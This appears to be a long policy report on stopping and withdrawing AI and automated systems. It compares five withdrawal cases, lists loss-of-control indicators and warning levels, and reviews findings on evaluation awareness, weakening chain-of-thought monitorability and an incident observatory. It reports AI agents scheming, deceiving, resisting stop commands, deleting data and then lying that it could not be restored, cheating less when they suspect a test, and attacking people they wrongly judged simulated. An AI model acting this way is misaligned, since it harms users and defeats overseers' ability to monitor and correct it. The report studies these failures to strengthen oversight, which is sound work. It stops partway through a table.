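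Several of the leading developers are American, so the US government has more to gain from a switch, but also more to lose if safety duties slow those developers down, which was Paul's concern. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network replies in Lieu's announcement that companies that can stop their agents will release products faster and win customers in riskier markets. This seems plausible for hospitals and banks, which would want to know how a supplier handles failures. But Beall offers no evidence that these sales would outweigh the cost, and a business customer that expects to lose sales during a shutdown could still prefer a supplier that no government can stop.

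A strict duty on hosted models might encourage some customers to move to open-weight models, which they can run themselves and which a later order to the developer would not affect. Lawmakers could respond by extending the duty to large cloud companies that run open-weight models, regardless of how much revenue they earn from each one. That would cover much of the commercial use, but not copies on private machines.

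## What happened when people tried to withdraw automated systems?

No country has yet tested a dedicated shutdown law for AI, but people have withdrawn automated systems for other reasons, and some attempts went much better than others. Five cases are documented well enough to compare. Three involve AI: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's models in the US government, and Cruise's driverless taxis. The other two involve software that followed fixed rules: Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, and the trading system of Knight Capital, an American stockbroker.

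### GPT-4o left ChatGPT twice

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model, especially when they used GPT-4o to come up with creative ideas, and that they preferred its warmth.

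OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded. On 29 January 2026 it announced that the model would be removed on 13 February, and it was. Between the two attempts, the company had used the complaints to change the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and had given users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

That is still 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The percentage may also understate how many people wanted the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. If the percentage is of all ChatGPT users, most of them may have been unable to choose the model.

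Even the second withdrawal was partial, because developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the interface for other companies' software (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). OpenAI has since let organisations keep some older models for a limited period while they adapt their work (*Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*).

OpenAI was replacing a product and did not present GPT-4o as dangerous, so the case can't show whether the company would have withdrawn the model over a safety problem despite customers' objections. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that the model was known for a people-pleasing style and that some users had become attached to it. This does show one way a safety withdrawal could meet resistance, since the users a model flattered would probably object the most if a company withdrew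 it for flattering them.

### Removing Claude from the US government

The government's dispute with Anthropic began over terms of use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, reports that the company's contracts prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told his staff to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording, and it refused on the 26th.

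President Trump responded on 27 February by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. "We don't need it," he wrote, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). The same post gave the Pentagon and other agencies six months to phase the technology out. PBS reported that it was already embedded in military platforms. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, by 2 September.

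Civilian agencies mostly used Claude for office work. FedScoop found in the government's AI inventories that Commerce Department staff used it to write analytical reports, a national laboratory was trying it for coding, and Customs and Border Protection used Anthropic and other suppliers to summarise documents. These agencies could switch quickly. Within days, the Treasury, NASA and two others told FedScoop that they had stopped using Claude or planned to stop. *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump's directive* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration removed Anthropic's products from the central purchasing scheme it runs for agencies.

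Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* reported that the State Department moved its internal chatbot to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 "for now". OpenAI had retired that model from ChatGPT weeks earlier but still offered it through the API. The department therefore had an immediate substitute, though it may not have been as good.

Removal took longer in national security work. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 23 June that parts of the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. This suggests they still had access nearly four months after the president's order. The timing was awkward because the United States and its closest intelligence partners were warning that advanced AI could soon speed up both cyberattacks and defence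 against them.

Anthropic fought the exclusion in court. The Pentagon had formally labelled Anthropic's products a supply-chain risk, a label more often given to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026). An appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. In a separate case, a judge had earlier found that the Pentagon acted illegally against Anthropic over the company's criticism of how AI is used (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

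The appeals court decided whether the Pentagon could exclude Claude, not whether it had finished removing it. A senior official said in early September that the supply chain risk label still stood, as reported in Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*, but that doesn't show whether the removal is complete either. The case is good evidence that agencies can replace an office assistant within days, but much weaker evidence about models built into military systems.

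### Cruise lost its permits in a day

In California, a company needs a permit to run driverless taxis, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can suspend the permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public. The DMV suspended the permit of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, on 24 October 2023. Cruise then paused its driverless service in San Francisco, according to Fox Business' *California suspends Cruise's autonomous robotaxis*.

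The suspension took effect immediately but came 22 days after the crash that led to it. On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

In January 2024 Cruise published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into what the company had told regulators after one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian (Cruise, 2024). More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met the California DMV and other officials on 3 October 2023. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the crash and answer any questions, so nobody pointed out the dragging to the DMV. In three of that day's meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly. The DMV said it eventually learned of the dragging from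 another agency.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and General Motors, did not interview the regulators, and couldn't establish which video the DMV had seen. Even by this fairly sympathetic account, a regulator that could stop the service overnight took three weeks to learn what many Cruise employees knew by the next morning.

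California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists several grounds for the suspension, including that a manufacturer has misrepresented information about safety. The rules therefore let the DMV act on what Cruise had told it as well as on how the cars drove. The DMV didn't have to work out how to repair the software, because Cruise had to satisfy the department to get its permits back.

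The DMV could also restrict Cruise without stopping it completely. In August it had halved Cruise's permitted fleet of 300 driverless cars in San Francisco after one hit a fire engine, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023). When it suspended the driverless cars in October, it still allowed Cruise to test cars with a safety driver. The suspension came after the pedestrian had been injured, and Cruise later cut its workforce heavily.

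### Robodebt continued for years after the warnings

Australia's Department of Human Services used Robodebt to find people who had received too much in benefits. Its software compared the income people declared each fortnight with the annual income their employers reported to the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person didn't explain why, the software spread the annual figure evenly over the period and calculated a debt.

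Suppose someone earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other half. Her employer reports $13,000 for the year. The software averages this over 26 fortnights and treats her as having earned $500 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. It may then bill her for benefits she was entitled to.

Officials knew about this before the scheme began. In 2014 the department's own analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those that staff had worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General’s Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), describes repeated chances to stop:

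| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law. | Officials leave averaging out of the proposal to Cabinet, which approves the scheme. |
| January 2017 | The media report many false debts, and the acting head of Human Services asks for legal advice. | The permanent head has staff stop work on the advice. Ministers defend the scheme. |
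| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an official watchdog, investigates. | The two departments mislead his office, and his April report concludes that the scheme's rules reflect the law. |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice says that averaging is not permissible. | Officials leave the advice in draft and don't act on it. |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers advise that a debt under challenge in court has no legal basis. | The department tries to end the case by recalculating the debt as zero, and seeks the Solicitor-General's opinion. |
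| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaging alone cannot prove a debt. | The government settles a second case and, on 19 November, announces that it will stop relying on averaging alone. |

The practice ended five years after the first legal warning. The Commission considered that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017, almost three years before the practice ended. The last step was also slower than the minister, Stuart Robert, later claimed. The Goulburn Post reported the Commission's finding that the department's secretary, Renée Leon, had acted first.

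No technical obstacle prevented the department from stopping earlier. Between February and August 2017, it suspended averaging for people who had received a first letter but hadn't completed a review. It also required staff to take a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging. This step did little to fix the main problem, because staff were still applying an unlawful rule.

The department had an older method it could return to. Before Robodebt, its officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year by hand, asking employers for details where necessary. From September 2016, Robodebt sent about 20,000 notices a week. Returning to manual review would have meant giving up most of the savings promised to Cabinet. The scheme was the largest part of a package expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The department fits Barrett and colleagues' description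 of unwilling controllers, who could stop a system but choose not to.

The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It could not give back the time people spent disputing false debts, or undo the distress. Some people died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them. By July 2017, the responsible minister knew of two such deaths in which the family had identified the scheme as a factor.

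### Knight Capital spent 45 minutes looking for the fault

Knight's failure on 1 August 2012 ended before noon. The main source is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, a US financial regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

In the preceding days, a technician had installed new trading code on seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held Power Peg, a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a marker that had once switched Power Peg on, so when customers' orders arrived with the marker, the eighth server started the old program.

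Power Peg split a large order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the shares and had not retested the program, so the server kept sending orders. It generated millions of them from 212 customer orders, which led to about 4 million trades.

The first sign was a series of 97 emails that an internal system began sending to staff at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. The emails mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that had a limit of $2 million. The limit was not connected to the trading system, so the orders continued. Knight did have an automatic shutdown elsewhere in the company, for certain strategies of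 one trading group.

Staff then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Undoing a recent update is often sensible, but here the fault was in the older version, which all eight servers could now run. Knight's technology staff had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

The orders stopped after about 45 minutes. By then, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of others. It lost over $460 million. Stopping the software could not cancel those positions, and other investors had also traded at distorted prices. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC (2013).

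### Conventional software and AI

Robodebt and Knight's trading system could not learn, plan or prevent their own shutdown. Their faults were also easier to prove than many AI faults would be. A lawyer could compare Robodebt's averaging rule with the law. An AI model that assessed benefit claims might make mistakes that could not be traced to a single rule, and its defenders could dismiss each one as an exception.

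Repairing the harm would probably be harder with AI too. Australia could identify the people it owed refunds because the same calculation had produced all their debts. If an AI system gave caseworkers bad recommendations that they sometimes followed, the agency might have to reopen every case to find out which decisions were wrong.

The human failures carry over to AI much better. Knight's staff ignored early messages and then investigated while the damage continued, much as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face break-in. Officials who hid legal advice about a simple formula could just as easily hide an unfavourable test of an AI model. Knight's failed repair is also a warning to companies that plan to replace a faulty AI model with the previous version, which may no longer work safely with everything they have changed around it.

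None of the three AI systems tried to stop its own withdrawal either, so the five cases offer no evidence about what would happen if one did.

### The five withdrawals compared

| System | Problem first seen | Decision to act | When it stopped | What delayed it | What could not be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | OpenAI reported no fault; it was replacing the model | August 2025, and again on 29 January 2026 | For about a day in August 2025, then on 13 February 2026; the API continued | Users' attachment and unfinished work | Some users' loss of a model they preferred |
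| Claude in the US government | Contract dispute from January 2026 | 27 February 2026 | Within days at some agencies; Pentagon deadline of 2 September | Use in military platforms | Work spent replacing or dropping tools |
| Cruise taxis | 2 October 2023, after an earlier collision in August | 24 October 2023 | Permits ended the same day | The DMV's incomplete information about the crash | The pedestrian's injuries |
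| Robodebt | Late 2014 | November 2019 | 19 November 2019, for debts based only on averaging | Promised savings and concealed legal advice | Deaths, distress and lost time |
| Knight Capital | 8:01 a.m., 1 August 2012 | No clear moment; staff first tried repairs | About 10:15 a.m. | Unread messages and no rule for disconnecting | Over $460 million in losses |

Five chosen cases can't show how often withdrawals succeed. Newspapers and public inquiries rarely cover a company that retires a system without complaint, so well-documented cases are an unusual sample. The five cases can show which explanations for delay fit the events, but not how much each possible cause matters.

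Having a ready substitute made several of these systems easier to withdraw. OpenAI failed to withdraw GPT-4o when some users found its replacement inadequate, and succeeded after changing the replacement and giving users another six months. Agencies that used Claude for writing and coding could switch to a competitor, while the Pentagon needed more time. Cruise's passengers could take a taxi with a driver. Robodebt was an exception because the old manual reviews could still check benefits but could not produce the savings ministers wanted from the scheme.

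Stopping a system is also easier when everyone knows who can order it. The law gave the DMV that power, and the president's order left agencies in little doubt. At Knight, the people who understood the software had no instructions on when to disconnect it. Many people had authority over Robodebt, but two departments shared responsibility for it. One minister also believed that Cabinet's decision required him to continue, although the Commission pointed out that he could still have investigated the problems and raised them with a more senior minister.

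Harm is easier to act on when it is visible in one place. Cruise's crash injured one person on a city street, and cameras recorded it. Robodebt harmed hundreds of thousands of people, but each could see only their own debt notice. When members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, the department corrected those cases but kept using averaging. The tribunal didn't publish those decisions, so other people with the same problem couldn't easily learn of them. Visibility wasn't enough at Knight, where senior staff could see the positions growing but couldn't quickly tell where they came from.

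The most revealing difference between these cases is probably who stood to lose from stopping the system. Paying customers, who could cancel their subscriptions, changed OpenAI's mind within a day. Welfare recipients had no such influence over the department that was billing them. They bore most of the harm, while stopping would have embarrassed ministers. Knight had every reason to act quickly because it was losing its own money, but that incentive was no help without a procedure. The DMV lost no revenue when it suspended Cruise, which made it easier to protect the public. But a regulator in that position could also stop a useful service too readily, because the losses would fall on the company and its passengers.

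## What signs would show that control is slipping?

Knight Capital's staff missed their early warning because the company had never set it up as a warning. Intelligence agencies try to avoid this mistake with a method called *indications and warning*, in which analysts decide in advance what to look for and what to do if they see it. American agencies developed it during the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack, such as troop movements or a build-up of military equipment, in time to respond.

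In this method, an *indicator* is something analysts decide beforehand to look for, and an *indication* is evidence that it is happening. For example, "fuel moves to forward airfields" could be an indicator on an analyst's list, and a photograph of tankers arriving at such an airfield would be an indication. An analyst who wrote the list in calmer times will also find it harder to explain the photograph away.

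### Seven indicators for AI

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, applied the method to AI in February 2026. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) draws on interviews, two simulated crises, and four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy experts, and proposes seven indicators.

| Indicator | What the AI system does | A possible sign |
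|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursues goals its operators don't share while appearing to follow theirs | Gaps in its written reasoning, or invented justifications |
| Manipulation | Finds and exploits vulnerable users or weakly supervised settings | Different behaviour towards people who are easier to influence |
| Deception | Systematically creates false beliefs, by misstatement or omission | Different answers in tests and in real use |
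| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement, for example by hiding errors | A return to old behaviour after a safety update |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, data or human help beyond what its operators allowed | Unexpected network connections or requests for permissions |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues a wrong goal that happened to match the right one in training | Good results in training and bad ones in new situations |
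| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becomes less safe or truthful while in use | Changes to the model that nobody logged |

Goal misgeneralisation is easiest to see in a simple game. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay at the far right of the level, and it succeeded. When they moved the coin to the middle, the agent ran past it to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, and the researchers could not have discovered this from its training.

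The categories overlap a good deal. A system that hides a mistake to avoid being turned off is both deceptive and self-preserving, and perhaps scheming. Some categories are also very broad. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure code as goal misgeneralisation, citing a study that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. But people write insecure code too, so a vulnerability is weak evidence that anyone is losing control of the system that wrote the code.

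The think tank also proposed a baseline and five warning levels, along the lines of Britain's terrorism threat levels.

| Level | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | A consistent pattern of incidents across deployments, two or more indicators together, or earlier oddities becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
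| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms and corrections fail, with harm on a large scale; or a system pursues its own goals with effects that spread across other systems |

The scale includes a threshold of reversibility. Above it, people can no longer return the systems to a safe state without destructive measures.

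Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven indicators have appeared in real deployments as well as in experiments, which rules out levels 0 and 1, although most of the cases they describe come from research. They take no formal position on the current level.

A more precise rating depends on how one reads the criteria. The coding system that deleted a company's live database also created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues link this case, and a similar one from a test of GPT-4, to deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming. The level 4 criteria include three indicators in one case, concealment and measurable harm, but this was an isolated incident, which belongs at level 2. The scale doesn't make clear whether meeting one level 4 criterion is enough or whether incidents must also be widespread.

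The levels also don't adjust for how much people use AI. If agents took 4.6 times as many actions in a year but behaved exactly as before, incidents would probably rise about 4.6-fold, and the level might rise too. The additional harm could justify a higher level, but it would not mean that any one system had become harder to control.

### Measuring the human side

All seven indicators concern what an AI system does, but the benefits office could lose control without any of them appearing. If its system made no mistakes for five years, the office would stay at level 0 while the people able to do the work gradually left. Level 5 does cover corrections that no longer work, but it applies only after control has been lost, which is too late to help prevent the loss.

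An organisation can therefore keep a second list of signs that concern the organisation itself. The five measures below are based on its ability to see what a system does, direct it, stop it and restore an acceptable earlier state. No agreed thresholds exist, so these readings are starting points that each organisation would need to adapt.

| Measure | Alarming reading | Reassuring reading |
|---|---|---|
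| Share of consequential actions that people check before they take effect | It falls every quarter, or reviewers miss most planted errors | It stays close to 100%, and reviewers catch most planted errors |
| Time from the first sign of trouble to a stop | Longer than the system needs to do serious harm, or unknown | Well within that time, in drills and in real incidents |
| Stop decisions put off because of dependence | Managers put off a stop more than once for the same fault | None, in a period when staff proposed stops and carried them out |
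| Date of the last successful drill without the system | Never, or before the last major change of staff or software | Within the past year, at a normal workload |
| Number of staff able to take over | Below the number that essential work requires | Above that number, with new people in training |

An action is consequential if it is hard to reverse or seriously affects somebody, as refusing a claim does. This definition should stay the same from year to year, because otherwise managers could improve the first reading by labelling fewer actions as consequential instead of checking more of them.

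The second measure has to be judged against how fast the harm grows. Knight took about two and a quarter hours from the first email to the last order, which was ruinously slow, but a benefits office that stopped wrongful refusals within two hours would be doing extremely well. Timing should start when the first sign appears in anyone's records, even if no manager hears of it. Otherwise the measure would miss delays like OpenAI's, where one team saw the agents' message board weeks before the break-in.

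A count of zero postponed stops can be misleading, because staff may have learned not to propose any. The organisation should also record how many stops staff proposed and how many went ahead. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, would record one that went ahead this year, when it paused its highest-risk tests after its agents acted against real people during a cyber test. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring before it resumed most of its testing in the autumn. AISI was right to make these changes first, though its decision was easier than the benefits director's because no household depends on a test to pay its rent.

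Drills and staff numbers both measure the ability to restore control. A drill succeeds if people do the essential work without the system for as long as a real outage might last. A drill held on a quiet afternoon, with the software still open, shows very little about whether staff could manage in a real one.

Staff numbers can give the earliest warning. In the example of the office that automated its claims, they would have been alarming after one year, when the office could have solved the problem by training five people. Four years later, it needed 46 recruits.

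Managers have a reason to report favorable measurements, so someone else should take some of them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes outside evaluators who work inside an AI company. They could check which agent activity the company monitors and read a sample of the runs its monitors flagged. They could presumably also check how long the company took to respond to each alert.

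Developers could publish more as well. Much monitoring relies on a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes down as it works. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that companies disclose five indicators of whether this monitoring still works, including whether outsiders can read the reasoning and how faithfully it reflects what the model is doing. At least one leading developer has already disclosed each of the five, so it would be hard for others to argue that disclosure isn't feasible.

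### How much should one sign count?

A sign is useful only if it is more common when control is slipping than when it isn't. Suppose an inspector thinks 10% of the offices she visits are losing control of an AI system, and at one office she finds that staff are checking a smaller share of decisions than before. Suppose also that this drop occurs in 80% of offices that are losing control, but in 40% of those that are not, perhaps because they have sensibly stopped checking trivial cases.

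Out of 1,000 offices, 100 are losing control and 80 of those show the sign. Of the other 900, 360 show it too. So 440 offices show the sign and only 80 of them have the problem:

0.10 × 0.80 ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.40) = 0.08 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 18%

The inspector's estimate should rise from 10% to about 18%, far below the 80% that someone might carelessly quote. The percentage of healthy offices that show the sign matters most here. If it were only 4%, the same observation would raise her estimate to about 69%.

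The inspector also learns something when this sign is absent, because an office that doesn't show it has about a 3.6% chance of being in trouble.

Several weak signs can add up. If the signs are independent, a second one with the same percentages would bring the estimate to about 31%, and a third to 47%. But they often won't be independent. Staff cuts, for example, might reduce checking, delay responses and cancel the annual drill all at once, and those three bad readings would be closer to one piece of evidence than to three. The same caution applies to the warning levels, because the number of indicators in a case can move it from level 3 to level 4, and one act of concealment can easily count as two or three indicators.

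Whether 18% is enough to act on depends on the cost of acting. Suppose dealing with the problem now would save the office $10 million. A $200,000 review that would certainly find the problem is worth ordering at any probability above 2%, while a $3 million shutdown is worth it only above 30%. At 18%, the inspector should ask for the review and leave the system running. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply similar reasoning to much larger stakes, arguing that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority.

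No one has measured these percentages for real AI systems yet. To learn how often the signs appear in an office that still has control of its AI systems, someone has to follow them up, including those that turn out to be false alarms.

### Models that suspect a test

Good test results are also evidence, but they are weaker evidence if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of AISI's findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

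That figure is the share of runs in which the model considered the possibility that it was in a test. It doesn't measure how often the model concluded that it was in one, or how often it changed its behaviour. It also comes from a single test, and there is no matching figure for ordinary use. If the model wondered whether it was being tested just as often while doing customers' work, its suspicion would cause much less of a difference between its behaviour in tests and its behaviour elsewhere.

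Two analyses of Anthropic's models from November come closer to measuring an effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's audit of Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal state, and in 43% of transcripts they linked the model's suspicion that it was being tested to a concrete choice it made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic said little or nothing about whether the suspicion made those choices better or worse.

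In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds, though, a tester whose intentions were obvious would have seen Fable 5.2 cheat about a fifth as often as it otherwise did.

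Passing a safety test is weaker evidence of safety if dangerous models can recognise the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in ten would behave dangerously in real use, and that safe models pass a test 95% of the time. If dangerous models pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 2.3%. If dangerous models recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers it only to 9.5%. The company would see the same result in both cases, but in the second it would be almost no evidence that the model is safe.

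Models don't always behave better when they suspect a scenario isn't real. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes work at Google DeepMind in which Gemini recognised that a scenario was artificial and took more unethical actions when it treated the scenario as a puzzle. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's own incident and found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

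A developer can't dismiss a bad result by pointing out that the model thought it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence. They are right, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones in a test can do the same outside it.

Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better in tests because of improved training or because they recognised the tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when somebody is evaluating them.

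Monitoring models in real use avoids part of the problem, but AISI's other results suggest that such monitoring is getting harder. AISI tested how well models solve mathematics problems without writing down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. When a model can work out more without writing, a monitor has less reasoning to read. Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning on request, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

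*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's article, reports that some of these properties are weakening "faster than we anticipated". AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Testers can at least measure how much a model's behavior changes when it suspects a test. They can run the same task with and without a hint that it is a test, as peralice did, and report both figures. They can also compare test results with records of real use. If the two differ widely, the records deserve more weight. Measures of the human side, such as how many caseworkers an office employs, have an advantage here because a model's suspicions don't affect them.

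### Alarms that people learn to ignore

People who have missed warnings can also overcorrect and raise far too many. After Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents and missed one. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. A second scan, by Claude, found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious.

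That was a reasonable way to search old records, and the result was reassuring. But as a live alarm system it would be unworkable without the second scan, because a person spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million alerts would need about 77 working years to review them.

Staff would soon stop reading alerts that came too often. Suppose a sensitive alarm detects 90% of real problems, but goes off so often that staff investigate only one alert in five. They will catch about 18% of the problems. A quieter alarm that detects only 60% will catch 60% if staff investigate every alert. In practice, the quieter alarm would catch more than three times as many problems, even though it does worse in laboratory tests.

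The usual remedy for frequent false alarms is to raise the threshold, but this can be too risky when a single missed event would be catastrophic. It is often better to keep the sensitive alarm and make the first response quick and minor, such as an automatic pause of one agent or a two-minute check by a second person. More disruptive responses can wait for stronger evidence. Staff should also record what every alert turned out to be, since otherwise nobody can tell a useless alarm from a good one that has had nothing to detect.

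National warning levels can have the same problem. If a government announced level 3 and kept it there for four years, most offices would treat level 3 as normal. A level is more likely to keep its meaning if each change requires a specific action, such as running a drill within 30 days, and if officials lower the level when the evidence points to less risk.

If an alarm has gone off every week for a year without leading anyone to a problem, staff should test it, for instance by planting a realistic fault to see whether the alarm detects it and whether anyone responds. If the alarm misses the fault, they should repair or replace the alarm. If it works but everyone ignores it, the organisation has learned that it would take much longer than it thought to stop the system after the first sign of trouble.

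## What do recorded incidents and tests show so far?

Much of the public evidence about misbehaving AI agents comes from people who complained about them online. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collects these complaints through its Loss of Control Observatory, which AISI funds. In August 2026 the Observatory's count made headlines because it had almost doubled in a month.

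### How the Observatory finds cases

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, explain the method. The Observatory searches X, formerly Twitter, for posts that mention AI together with a term for scheming or a reaction such as shock. Each post must include an image or a link to a shared chat, because the researchers want to see a transcript of what the AI system did. A cheap AI model discards the clearly irrelevant posts, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the rest from 0 to 9. The researchers keep posts that score at least 5 and merge those that describe the same event. From 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, the numbers were:

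| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging | 698 |

Eastern Eye reports that the Observatory counts a case as a loss-of-control incident if clear evidence suggests scheming or related behaviour. Related behaviour can be a single action against the user's wishes, even one the agent takes openly. The 2026 international definition is much stricter, and probably none of the 698 incidents would meet it.

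Of the 698 incidents, 516 only just qualified, with a score of 5. This score means that misconduct is a better explanation than an ordinary error, but that the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful. Another 152 incidents scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When the maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

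Two researchers rated 52 posts to test the scoring. Claude agreed with their joint verdict slightly better than they agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But 52 posts are too few to reveal a small error rate that would still matter. If Claude wrongly gave a 5 to just 0.2% of the roughly 182,500 other posts that passed the screening, about 365 of the 895 posts it scored 5 would be mistakes. The researchers told Claude to choose the lower score when in doubt, which should reduce such mistakes.

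The harm was mostly limited or easy to repair. One agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. Another deleted a system that held two and a half years of students' work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the more severe cases may be due to incompetence, such as misreading an instruction, rather than a hidden goal. An agent that ignores a stop command is out of its user's control whatever the cause, but the cause affects how developers should fix the problem.

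### Did incidents double in July?

The Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The increase looks less dramatic in the longer series.

| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
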